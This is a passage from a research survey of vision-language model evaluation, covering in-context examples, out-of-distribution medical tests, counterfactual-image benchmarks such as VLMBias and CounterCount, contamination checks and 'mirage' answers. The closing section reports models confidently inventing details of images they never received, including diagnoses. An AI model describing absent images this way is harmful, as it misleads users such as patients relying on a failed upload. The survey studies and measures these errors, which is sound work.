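When the model answered questions about an image, the example images in the prompt hardly mattered. Removing them or replacing them with random ones lowered scores by only 1.2 to 1.5 points. Removing the example questions lowered scores by 3.5 points on average, and replacing them with random questions lowered scores by 9.5. The prompt always included the image being asked about, so this doesn't mean that the model ignored images altogether.

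The example images mattered more in other tasks. In captioning, example captions without their images raised the score by 31 points, probably because the model picked up the captions' style and vocabulary. Adding the images raised it by another 20 points. In classification, example labels without images barely helped.

Baldassini and colleagues also tried choosing examples that resembled the new image, which greatly improved classification. But a simple vote among the examples' labels, weighted by each example's similarity to the new image, matched the model's accuracy. The model also tended to copy. In the question-answering task, it gave the same answer as the last example in 12% of cases, excluding yes-or-no answers.

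If a model learned the task from the examples instead of voting and copying, examples from a different dataset should help too, as long as the task is the same. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, found that such examples often added nothing or lowered accuracy. Some of the loss came from formatting, as when a model gave a correct two-word answer and the scoring accepted only one word. They also tested newer models, with and without written reasoning in the examples. Without the reasoning, LLaVA-CoT's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 91.5% with one example to 84.8% with eight. When the examples included reasoning, accuracy still fell, but by less, from 92.8% to 90.5%.

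Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, reached a similar conclusion after testing seven models on captioning. The models attended mainly to the text in the prompt. Training on mixed text and images improved their use of examples, as with Flamingo, but they still did not combine text and images well.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) revises this account for larger models. The researchers used tasks that a model can't solve from text alone, such as naming the shape of a stop sign redrawn as a diamond. They balanced the answers in the examples as far as possible, so that a model would gain little by repeating the most common one. With 16 examples, the 235-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL gained 27.2 points on the altered images and 2.9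 on ordinary ones. Its accuracy on ordinary images was already high, which left little room for improvement. That high accuracy also shows that the model had no trouble with the answer format, so the examples must have helped with the altered images in some other way.

Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the altered images. Size may therefore partly explain why the 9-billion-parameter IDEFICS seemed to use so little of its examples. But the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. The text "How many legs are visible? Five" next to a picture of a dog already signals that unusual answers are possible, whether or not the model uses the picture. Finding out whether large models need the example images would require removing them, as Baldassini and colleagues did.

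### Drawings, satellite images and X-rays

In *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including LLaVA, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3, on 20 datasets. They began without examples in the prompt, to see whether the models needed them to handle unfamiliar data. Eleven datasets cover synthetic shifts, such as recoloured digits, and natural ones, such as changes of style or location. The other nine contain medical images and pictures of molecules.

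| Dataset | Guessing | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches (PACS) | 14.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| 345 kinds of object in several styles (DomainNet) | 0.3% | 78.4% | 81.0% | 65.5% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 11.6% | 23.2% | 31.2% | 38.0% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 14.3% | 48.7% | 57.1% | 96.5% |
| Chest X-rays (NIH-Chest) | 5.0% | 9.8% | 13.4% | 29.4% |
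| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 50.0% | 47.2% | 48.5% | 94.8% |
| Molecules (DrugOOD, assay version) | 50.0% | 50.4% | 51.9% | 82.1% |

On everyday objects in different styles, the best general models matched or beat the specialised systems. On medical and molecular images they fell far behind, even though these tests mostly have fewer categories. Averaged over the nine medical and molecular datasets, Gemini 1.5 scored 45.6% and the specialised systems 79.9%, while guessing would score 38.3%. Zhang and colleagues call all the models' predictions on these datasets near-random. That description fits the tissue slides and most results on molecules, but it is too strong for skin lesions, where Gemini's accuracy was four times that of guessing.

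Zhang and colleagues then tested three explanations for the failures. The models might misunderstand the specialist terms in the question, their vision encoders might miss the relevant features, or they might lack learned links between those features and the categories, a problem the paper calls a mapping deficiency.

To test whether the terms were the problem, the researchers added explanations of the field and of each category to the prompt. Gemini's average rose by 1.4 points and GPT-4's fell by 22.8. GPT-4 scored 5% on one molecular test with two possible answers, where random guessing would score about 50%. It probably failed to give a valid answer in most cases, so the score is weak evidence about whether it understood the terms. In a more informative check, GPT-4o wrote questions about the prompts and graded other models' answers from 0 to 10. Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2-VL averaged 9 or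 more. They evidently understood the text, but a model can explain that melanomas have irregular borders and still not recognise an irregular border in an image.

To test the encoder, the researchers trained a linear probe on CLIP's image embeddings, using labelled medical and molecular images. The probe classified 84% of the skin lesions correctly, compared with 21.9% for zero-shot CLIP, so the embeddings contain useful information about lesions. Some other probe results look too good. The probe scored 100% on the satellite images and 74% on the chest X-rays, while the best specialised systems in the same paper scored 38% and 29.4%. Either the researchers tested the probe on an easier version of these tasks, or its training images were very similar to its test images.

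The remaining explanation was the missing links, which a few labelled examples in the prompt should supply. The researchers simplified the tests for this experiment, so the scores are not comparable with those in the table. GPT-4, for instance, now scored 63.4% on the chest X-rays without examples. With eight examples, GPT-4's accuracy on a set of lung X-rays called XCOVFour rose from 45.3% to 84.3%, and Gemini's on skin lesions rose from 53.3% to 75.6%. Neither model improved consistently on the tissue slides or the molecules. Zhang and colleagues suggest that predicting a molecule's activity requires more knowledge than a few examples can provide.

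Examples from a different domain within the same dataset helped almost as much as examples from the same domain as the test images. An uneven mix of answers among the examples usually hurt performance, which fits the voting that Baldassini and colleagues observed. When seven of the eight examples belonged to one group, Gemini's accuracy on the lung X-rays was about 10 to 13 points lower than with an even mix.

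Misleading examples had less consistent effects. In such a set, all the dogs might be photographs and all the cats drawings, while the test images reverse this. A model that learns to label drawings as cats will then get everything wrong. With two misleading examples, GPT-4's accuracy on coloured digits fell from 89.6% to 49.0%, and with eight it recovered to 80.3%. On DomainNet, two misleading examples lowered its accuracy from 85% to 73%, but eight raised it to 97%. The extra examples may have made the intended task clearer despite the misleading pattern.

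### Where the information gets lost

"Mapping deficiency" describes a missing link but doesn't identify which part of the model is responsible. The link could be missing in the connector or the language model, and sometimes the encoder may have failed to pass on the necessary detail.

The best-known evidence against the encoder comes from *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which collected pairs of images that CLIP gives nearly the same embedding although people easily notice a difference. If the embeddings were identical, no later part of the model could distinguish the images, but a later part could in principle still use the small difference that remains. The pairs therefore show that CLIP makes some distinctions hard to recover, without showing that it erases them. The encoder seems adequate for other details. For example, the linear probe by Vo and colleagues could tell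 leg counts apart almost perfectly.

Zhang's results are weaker evidence about the connector than they first appear. The probe used the encoder's output, while the models' written answers also depended on the connector and the language model, so either could have caused the gap between the two. The probe was also trained on labelled medical images, while the models it was compared with were given none. Probing each stage in turn, as *Response Wide Shut* (2024) did, is a better way to find where information is lost. The experiment that withheld zebras is stronger evidence about the connector, because the encoder and the language model each had the concept and only the data linking them was missing.

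Wang and colleagues worked out which word each image position inside the language model most resembled. In a picture of a three-legged peacock, some positions resembled "peacock", which favours the usual answer of two, and others resembled "leg". After 16 examples, the models attended less to the "peacock" positions and more to the "leg" positions when answering.

Attention shifts alone don't establish a cause, so the researchers also blocked the positions that favour the usual answer, this time without any examples in the prompt. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 4 on the counting task rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of random positions helped less on all five tasks. The encoder and connector processed the images the same way in each case, so the information needed for many of the right answers must already have reached the language model, where something else outweighed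 it. Wang and colleagues cite *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) as earlier evidence that these models contain visual information their answers don't reflect.

This explanation also has limits. Examples did not reliably help the models count 8 to 16 plain shapes, where no familiar animal suggests a wrong answer, so the models seem to be weak at counting itself in that task. Accuracy on ordinary animals also fell by 6 to 7 points in the two largest models, perhaps because the examples biased them towards unusual leg counts. That bias can't explain the whole gain on altered animals, though, because a model that merely avoided answering "two" would still have to choose the right number.

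The weak point depends on the task. The encoder may pass on little information about a subtle visual difference, and the model may not link images of a rare disease to its name. Information about an extra leg may get through the encoder but have too little influence on the answer. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models.

### People and models in late 2026

Leading models now score so high on several of the older tests that the results barely distinguish the best ones. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes the visual tests MMStar, CV-Bench and MMVP, which was built from pairs that CLIP confuses, as largely saturated.

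In July 2026, the same paper introduced ActiveVision, a test on which people still do far better than models. Its 17 tasks require looking at an image repeatedly, for instance to trace a path through a maze, count the loops in a tangle or find the one outline that differs. No short description of the picture contains the answer. The researchers generated the geometry by computer, so they know the right answers exactly, and then used an image generator to make the pictures look realistic.

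GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, with nine of 85 items correct (10.6%), but it got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about 34 seconds per item. With so few items, GPT-5.5's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 19%, so the order of the models is uncertain, but the gap between models and people is far too large to be due to chance.

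The models missed a larger share of the objects in pictures that contained more of them. When tracing a path, they usually went wrong within the first two steps, and when comparing pictures, they tended to answer that nothing differed. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the cost almost a hundredfold but improved accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%.

Models did much better when they could write and run their own image-processing code, with Fable 5 solving 50.6% of the items and GPT-5.5 solving 37.6%. Fable 5 took about 14 minutes and cost $7.63 per item. The code often failed on realistic textures. In one maze, a program classified a shadowed hedge as a path, and the model accepted the resulting route even though the error was visible in the picture.

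These results predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar interactive environments by acting in them. Astra scored 62.7% with software that let it keep notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI claims 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Neither test involves tracing a tangled rope in a realistic picture, so these scores don't predict how Astra would do on ActiveVision. But they are a reason not to treat the July results as the limit of what the newest models can do.

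### Which images were unfamiliar?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the domains on which the models did well may have been in their training data. PACS dates from 2017 and DomainNet from 2019, so developers could have collected copies from the web, deliberately or not. Even without copies, the models may have trained on millions of other sketches and cartoons. Training on such images made a large difference to CLIP in the retraining experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Outsiders cannot repeat those experiments on GPT-4 or Gemini, so they can only assume that a test is "out-of-distribution" for these models.

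Low scores are also ambiguous, because the models may have trained on few chest X-rays, or on many without learning to read them. The best specialised system scored only 29.4% on that dataset, so the task is hard even after training on plenty of relevant images, and a low score is poor evidence that X-rays were unfamiliar to a model.

ActiveVision uses newly made images, so models trained before the test was created cannot have seen them. But mazes and spot-the-difference puzzles are common on the web, and the models may well have trained on many of them. They would then be failing at a familiar kind of task, which is a different weakness from being unable to handle something new. Once the test is public, later models could also train on the images themselves.

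## Testing models on images that contradict what is usual

When a model misreads a chest X-ray, it is hard to tell which rule it applied, if any. Counterfactual images make this easier, because the tester knows in advance which wrong answer the usual rule would produce.

### Why overgeneralising can pay in training

Training can reward a model for applying a rule too widely, because exceptions are rare. Bayes' rule shows when this happens:

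$$\frac{P(\text{five} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{four} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{five})}{P(\text{four})} \times \frac{P(\text{image} \mid \text{five})}{P(\text{image} \mid \text{four})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the strength of the visual evidence. Suppose there is one five-legged dog for every 100,000 four-legged ones, and the evidence in a picture favours five legs by 1,000 to 1. The product is 1/100, so four legs is still 100 times as likely as five.

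Counting mistakes gives the same result. A leg detector might always detect a fifth leg but also report one by mistake in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary dogs, perhaps because a tail hangs down. Among 100,000 ordinary dogs and one five-legged dog, it would raise 100 false alarms and one correct one. A model that relies on the detector would make 100 mistakes, while a model that always answers "four" would make one, so training favours the second model.

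If half the dogs in a test have five legs, the ranking reverses. The model that relies on the detector is wrong 0.05% of the time, and the other model is wrong 50% of the time. A model can therefore score low on altered pictures and still perform very well on ordinary ones. A low score matters most in jobs where the task is to find exceptions, such as inspecting products for defects.

The Bayesian account also predicts that telling a model that exceptions are common will change its answers a great deal. If an instruction raised the prior odds of a fifth leg to 1 to 10, the same visual evidence would bring the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of five legs. Models' answers often change much less than this, so the account is better as an explanation of why training might produce the error than as a description of what the models compute.

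### Objects that usually appear together

LLaVA and similar models often described things that weren't in the picture, an error called object hallucination. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, the best-known early test for this error. It asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Half of the questions are about absent objects, which the researchers chose at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from the objects that most often accompany those in the picture. For a photograph of a plate and a knife, the last method might produce a question about a fork. Models generally did worst on these questions, as one would expect if they relied on which objects usually go together.

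LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly every question, which gives a score of about 50% whatever the objects are. When a model agrees this often, yes-or-no questions can't separate its habit of agreeing from an expectation about forks. This habit persists, so Alzahrani and colleagues left yes-or-no questions out of their 2026 test.

POPE also contains mistakes from COCO, the photograph collection that supplied its labels. If the labellers overlooked a fork, a model that correctly reported it was marked wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked the labels in *RePOPE* and found that the errors were unevenly spread across the parts of the test. Correcting them noticeably changed the ranking of the models.

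Removing an object from a picture allows a cleaner comparison because the rest of the scene stays the same. In a 2024 study cited by Vo and colleagues, Ye-Bin and colleagues erased common objects from photographs and found that models often still reported them.

### Seven subjects with one detail changed

Several earlier tests put a misleading suggestion into the question, such as asking "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" about a picture in which the cat was smaller. A model might then answer wrongly because of the wording. Vo and colleagues avoided this problem by asking neutral questions. Their pictures of five-legged dogs are part of a larger test, VLMBias, which covers seven subjects.

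The five models from the dog test averaged 17.05% accuracy on the full test, compared with 100% on 66 unaltered images. On the full test, 75.70% of their answers matched the usual value. The last column of the table gives results for three other models, Moondream and two versions of Molmo, whose developers trained them to point at objects.

| Subject | Change | Five leading models of 2025 | Models trained to point |
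|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% | 56.35% |
| Car and shoe logos | A changed element, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.13% | 15.22% |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% | 50.28% |
| Chess and xiangqi | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25% | 32.06% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26% | 38.69% |
| Optical illusions | Sizes or angles that reverse the usual answer | 50.87% | 53.37% |
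| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 6.15% |
| Average | | 17.05% | 36.02% |

The average is slightly inflated because the illusion questions have only two possible answers and about half of those images are unaltered. The five models scored 23.74% on the altered illusions alone and averaged 11.4% over the other six subjects.

The errors were also stable. When the researchers ran two of the models five times, each gave its most frequent answer about 93% of the time. The models' stated confidence averaged 91%. Repeating a question or asking a model how confident it is would therefore do little to reveal these mistakes.

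To find out what prompts the usual answer, the researchers removed the surroundings of the counted parts. For animals, they cropped the picture to the lower half, which contains the legs. Accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Writing the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas" above a shoe, lowered accuracy by 4.49 points. Both results suggest that recognising the subject contributes to the error. However, "background" is a loose term for what they removed, because the crop also hides most of the animal.

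A similar effect appears with patterned grids, which require no knowledge of animals or brands. Each grid has 6 to 12 rows and the same number of columns. The number of marks per cell rises from one at the edge to a maximum in the middle, but one cell has the wrong number of marks or a wrong shape. For example, a cell that should have three marks might contain two. Nobody had published these grids, so the models could not have learned the right numbers from the web. Even so, 56% of their wrong answers were the number that would fit the pattern.

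The expectation here comes from the rest of the image, so it isn't strictly a prior. The model may have learned a more general rule in training, that patterns continue. The other 44% of the errors followed no such rule. The models trained to point did even worse on the grids than the other models, which suggests that finding and reading one small cell is difficult in itself.

### CounterCount

VLMBias mostly changes a count by one, and some of its counts are large, such as the stripes on a flag, which would be tedious for a person to count. Alzahrani and colleagues designed CounterCount to avoid this. Its image pairs cover 379 subjects, from geckos to cottages, and most of the counts are small. Many of the changes are obvious, such as giving a giraffe five heads. A model chooses among four numbers, including the right count and the usual one.

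People scored 98.9% on the ordinary images and 97.5% on the altered ones. The 16 models, with their reasoning mode turned off, averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. Of the models in this setting, the largest Gemma 4 model did best on altered images, with 64.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on ordinary images, with 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones.

Each answer in the human score is the majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes. These people had also passed an entrance test in which six of the ten images were altered, so they knew that unusual counts could occur. The models had no such warning in the main test. Telling them that some images were altered and that they should count only what was visible raised their average by just 4.3 points, so the missing warning explains little of the gap.

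The small effect of the warning also fits poorly with a literal Bayesian account, because a model that updated its prior properly should have gained much more, unless its visual evidence was weak. Vo and colleagues found similarly small effects in VLMBias, where telling models to ignore prior knowledge added 1.87 points and asking them to check their answer added 2.70.

Accuracy varied greatly by category. Accuracy on flags was 78% in CounterCount but 9.25% in VLMBias, though the two tested different models and also changed the flags in different ways. A second red circle on the Japanese flag is much stronger visual evidence than one extra star among many. The hardest category was insects, spiders and other crawling creatures, at 20%. These animals have many thin legs, and models gave the usual number 73% of the time.

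The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on the effect of model size. In VLMBias, larger versions of two open model families gave the usual answer more often than smaller ones. In Qwen2.5-VL, for example, the rate rose from 52.56% to 67.94%. Models that know more may also rely more on what they know. In CounterCount, larger models were more accurate and gave the usual answer less often in every family except Gemma 3. Most of the CounterCount models are newer and may have been trained differently, so size alone probably has no fixed effect.

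Three other experiments with CounterCount tested what triggers the error:

- **Naming.** Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. The picture was enough for a model to recognise the subject.
- **Blurring.** The researchers kept the counted parts sharp and blurred everything else. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points, and the share of usual answers fell by 4.8. The remaining parts often still gave the subject away, since a sharp leg may be enough to identify a bird.
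- **Reasoning.** Letting four of the models reason before answering raised accuracy by 3.8 points. This comes from a single run with some randomness in the answers.

In VLMBias, accuracy rose to about 40% as models reasoned for longer, and then fell. Models may reason for longer about harder questions, so the fall doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors.

Alzahrani and colleagues then measured attention in the open models, which is the weight that a model gives to each region of the image when it produces its answer. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, the counted parts received 35.2% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. In a smaller Gemma 3 model, the difference was 19.6%. The parts might both attract more attention and be easier to count in clearer pictures, so this comparison doesn't show that the extra attention caused the right answers.

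To test for one, the researchers increased the attention to the counted parts. Adding log 3 to a part's attention score triples its weight before the model rescales all the weights to sum to one. A region with 10% of the attention would then get 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. Increasing the attention raised accuracy in all 14 open models, by an average of 3.3 points. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried 12 settings for each model and kept the best. Someone also has to mark the relevant region by hand, so the method is useful for diagnosis but wouldn't help an ordinary user.

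Increasing attention to the right region adds no information, so the 3.3-point gain shows that the models had some evidence they weren't using. But the gain is small compared with the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered images, and it leaves most of the errors unexplained. Wang and colleagues got a larger improvement by blocking the image positions that favour the usual answer, which suggests that competing information matters at least as much as too little attention to the legs.

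### Could poor counting explain the errors?

In CounterCount, 77% of the models' errors gave the usual count instead of the number shown in the image. Alzahrani and colleagues took this as evidence that poor counting was not the cause. Each question has three wrong options, so only about a third of random errors would have matched the usual count. The multiple-choice format didn't create this pattern, because the share was still about 74% when models had to supply a number themselves.

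Yes-or-no questions give a similar result. Vo and colleagues showed models altered pictures and asked, for example, whether an animal had four legs. The models were right 25.11% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A model that couldn't see the relevant details might score about 50%, but a much lower score requires something that favours the wrong answer. The models' general tendency to answer "yes" could be part of the reason, since "no" was always correct for these pictures.

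The results on ordinary images in CounterCount are less direct evidence that models recall answers instead of counting. On altered images, accuracy fell from 69% when there were two things to count to 20% when there were seven or more. On ordinary images, accuracy did not decline as the numbers grew. If the models had counted in both cases, accuracy should have fallen in both, so they were probably recalling many of their right answers on the ordinary images.

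The decline on altered images also shows that the models have trouble counting. An experiment with hints makes this clearer. Vo and colleagues gave two models pictures of a normal animal and an animal with an extra leg, both correctly labelled, and then asked about a new animal. In the strongest version, they also told the models that the new animal had an unusual number of legs.

| Model | Condition | Right | Usual number |
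|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No examples | 9.52% | 79.67% |
| GPT-4.1 | Examples | 25.27% | 70.70% |
| GPT-4.1 | Examples described as verified, plus hint | 60.81% | 30.40% |
| o4-mini | No examples | 0.18% | 97.25% |
| o4-mini | Examples | 1.84% | 80.51% |
| o4-mini | Examples described as verified, plus hint | 8.30% | 13.04% |

GPT-4.1 behaved roughly as the Bayesian account predicts. It usually gave the right number when there was a reason to expect an exception. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini also stopped giving the usual number, but in most cases switched to another wrong one. Its written reasoning sometimes included doubts about whether the labels on the examples were correct. Apparently, o4-mini also couldn't count the legs reliably, a problem that its strong expectation of the usual number had hidden.

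Removing the surroundings led to a similar mixture. The share of usual answers fell by about 41 points but accuracy rose by only 21, so other mistakes replaced many of the usual answers.

Vo and colleagues also applied their linear probe to later stages of a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. The probe's accuracy fell slightly, from 95.26% at the encoder's output to 91.24% after the connector and 89.08% at the last layer of the language model. Yet the complete model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals, so the information apparently reached the last layer without affecting the answer.

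The probe may have learned to detect traces of editing instead of legs, because the researchers made the five-legged animals by editing pictures of normal ones, and the probe trained on more than 5,000 images from the same process. A second test with plain rectangles avoids this problem, and there the probe distinguished four from five with 99.42% accuracy. The complete model scored only 65.52% on the rectangles, so it counted poorly even when there was no usual number to mislead it. It did worse on the animals, at 49.71%.

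Together, these results indicate that expectation is the main cause of the errors and weak counting a smaller one, in proportions that vary by model. Training models to locate what they count seems to help with both. When the two Molmo models marked each leg with a point before answering, they were right 83% and 90% of the time on the animals. The models were not made to point every time, so the cases where they did may have been easier. But starting the question with "Count" instead of "How many" made them point more often and raised their accuracy over all subjects from 29.49% to 45.29%. The same change raised the accuracy of the five leading models by only 1.2 percentage points.

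### Scores in 2026

The average of 17.05% describes models from the first half of 2025. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which scored 30.72%. It got 84.72% on chess pieces but only 4.76% on animals. (Their table gives GPT-5 the same score for game boards and patterned grids, and does so for another model too. This is probably a copying error, so GPT-5's average may be somewhat off.)

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reported much higher scores. Its results page for *Seed2.0* compares its models with others on VLMBias and on several tests of ordinary visual skill. CountBench tests ordinary counting, VLMs Are Blind uses simple shapes, and BabyVision is a harder perception test.

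| Model | VLMBias | CountBench | VLMs Are Blind | BabyVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 | 95.5 | 98.6 | 60.6 |
| Seed1.8 | 62.0 | 96.3 | 93.0 | 30.2 |
| Seed2.0 Mini | 58.4 | 95.5 | 93.1 | 38.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 | 97.3 | 97.5 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 91.2 | 84.2 | 37.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4 | 90.3 | 77.2 | 16.2 |

ByteDance took Gemini's VLMBias and BabyVision scores from a technical report, so the conditions may differ. GPT-5.2's score of 28.0 is close to what Vo and colleagues found for GPT-5, which suggests that ByteDance scored the test similarly. The scores can't be compared with those on CounterCount, which uses different images and where the models did not reason before answering.

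A third-party listing, AnotherWrapper's *Vlmsarebiased* (2026), reports an even higher VLMBias score of 83.6% for Seed2.1 Pro, which ByteDance's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) introduced in June. It lists the smaller Seed2.1 Turbo at 68.3%. The listing's figure for Seed2.0 Mini matches ByteDance's, but the results table in ByteDance's *Seed2.1* does not include VLMBias. The 83.6% is unconfirmed but plausible, since that table shows Seed2.1 Pro at 73.7 on BabyVision, 13 points above its predecessor. Among the scores compared here, the highest that a developer has published itself is 77.4%.

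Better vision may explain part of the progress, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the lowest scores on VLMBias and on both of the easier visual tests. But something more specific than general visual skill also seems to separate these models. Gemini 3 Pro nearly matches Seed2.0 Pro on simple shapes and slightly beats it on ordinary counting, yet it is 27 points behind on VLMBias. Seed1.8 is 34 points ahead of GPT-5.2 on VLMBias but 7 points behind it on BabyVision.

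One possible explanation is training on altered images. VLMBias has been public since 2025, and any developer with an image generator can make more images like its five-legged dogs and four-striped shoes. Such training needn't copy the test itself and may be a sensible way to fix the problem. ByteDance's results page doesn't describe the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened. Other possible explanations are training on exact counting and step-by-step inspection of the image during reasoning.

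Training on altered images may help a model only with images similar to those it was trained on. When Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with unusual pairs of objects, the problem nearly disappeared on similar photographs but hardly changed on generated pictures. A new test could show whether the Seed models have the same limitation. It would include ordinary pictures as well as subjects and alterations unlike any in VLMBias, such as a violin with six strings or a clock with thirteen hours. A model that bases its answers on each image should do well on both kinds, while one that has learned to answer as if every picture were altered might do well on the altered ones but start to make mistakes on the ordinary ones.

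### Group averages applied to individual people

The same error can affect how a model describes a person. Fraser and Kiritchenko tested this in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024). They generated sets of pictures that showed a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman in the same everyday scene, keeping the background and activity as similar as possible. They asked several models of LLaVA's generation about the pictures, and the answers differed significantly depending on the person's apparent gender or race.

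A made-up example shows how such a difference could arise. Suppose 90% of the women in hospital scrubs in a model's training data are nurses and 10% are doctors. A model that called every such woman a nurse would be right 90% of the time, but it would mislabel every doctor. If a picture contained a detail five times as likely to appear with a doctor as with a nurse, "nurse" would still be more likely, by 9 to 5. This prior is far weaker than the one about dogs' legs, so moderately strong evidence, such as a readable name badge, would be enough to overcome it.

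Often, though, the picture contains no such evidence. A fifth leg is visible in the picture, but a person's job, income or honesty usually isn't. Better vision can't correct the answer then, so the right response is that the picture doesn't show it. Fraser and Kiritchenko needed matched pictures for the same reason. They had no correct answer to score against, so they could only check whether the model's answer changed when the person in the picture changed.

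Matched pictures have their own weakness, because image generators also tend to draw what is usual. When Vo and colleagues asked for an Audi with five rings, the generator often drew the usual four. A generator might similarly change a person's clothes or expression along with their gender or race, and a model could then be responding to the clothes or expression instead. The study is also too old to show how often current models make this mistake.

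## Testing models with the image removed

A tester can ask a model "How many legs does the dog in this picture have?" without attaching a picture. If the model outputs "four" and this matches the answer key, the answer must have come from the wording of the question, general knowledge about dogs, a memorised copy of the test item, or luck. Running a whole benchmark this way shows how much of its score a model could have got without images, and how often it responds that the picture is missing.

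### Early checks for leaked and unnecessary images

OpenAI could search its own training data when it checked GPT-4's exams for contamination in 2023, but outsiders usually have to test the finished model. In *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), Lin Chen, Jinsong Li and colleagues gave text-only language models the questions from six popular image benchmarks. Google's Gemini Pro got 42.9% right on MMMU, a set of college-level questions in 30 subjects, where random guessing would get 22.1%. For 57.2% of the questions in ScienceQA, another of the benchmarks, at least six of eight language models gave the right answer.

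Some questions could be answered without the image. "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" contains its own answer, and "What is the capital of Nebraska?" can be answered from general knowledge without the map. The researchers removed every question that more than two of the eight models could answer, which reduced 22,401 questions to 11,607, and then chose 1,500 by hand. On the resulting test, MMStar, language models without images did about as well as random choice or worse. GPT-4 with high-resolution images scored 57.1%.

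Lin Chen and colleagues also proposed measuring leakage by taking a vision-language model's score without images and subtracting the score its language model got before multimodal training. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, 17.9 points more than its language model, Mixtral, which scored 25.7%. The researchers took such differences as a sign that test items had leaked into the multimodal training data. But multimodal training can also teach a model to pick an option instead of refusing to answer. Two worked examples in the prompt raised Mixtral's score to 35.1% without further training, so more than half of the difference could come from this effect rather than leakage.

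In *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) looked for contamination by changing test items in ways that shouldn't matter to a model that understands them. Their method, MM-Detect, moves the right answer of a multiple-choice question to a different letter. For captions, it translates the text into Chinese and back, and compares how well the model fills in missing keywords before and after. A drop in accuracy suggests the model had memorised the original.

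MM-Detect was tested on versions of LLaVA-1.5 trained on data that included 1,340 test questions from ScienceQA. These versions scored 69.4% to 71.5%, while a clean version scored 61.4%. Shuffling the answer options lowered the contaminated versions' scores by 2.1 to 3.4 points and did not lower the clean version's. MM-Detect can find deliberate contamination, but it misses most of the effect. After shuffling, the contaminated versions still led the clean one by 5.9 points on average, about two-thirds of their original 9-point lead.

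Song and colleagues then tested 12 models on five benchmarks and concluded that contamination was widespread, especially in closed models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 5.3 points on ScienceQA's training questions and by 2.4 points on its test questions, but did not fall on the newer MMStar. GPT-4o's accuracy did not drop on any of these, though it fell by 3.7 points on COCO captions. These results are thin evidence for a general conclusion. One open model gained 5.2 points on MMStar when the answer options changed order. Memorised answers can't explain that gain, so chance or a preference for certain letters may also have caused some of the drops.

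The researchers also tried to separate leaked text from leaked images. To find leaked text, they gave the language models inside several open systems MMStar questions without the images and told them to answer "I don't know" when unsure. Llama 2 still got 25.6% right, and the others got between 3.4% and 13.2%. Song and colleagues attribute these correct answers to test questions in the language models' training text. They report checking that the instruction suppressed lucky guesses, but 25.6% is almost exactly what random choice would give on MMStar. To find leaked images, they compared the benchmarks' sources with what developers had published about their training data. Drops were often larger where there was known overlap, but some models with no known overlap also showed drops.

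### Descriptions of images that don't exist

The best-known study of missing images is *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), which came from Stanford in March 2026. It uses "mirage" for an answer that describes, without expressing doubt, an image the model never received. The researchers wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without images to models that included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models gave mirage answers more than 60% of the time. When the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models gave them 90% to 100% of the time.

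The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342", and a crowd of 98 people. Asked the same question about an object in the sky, one model described Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon. When asked for a diagnosis from a missing medical image, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases more often than normal findings, which could be dangerous if a patient's upload failed.

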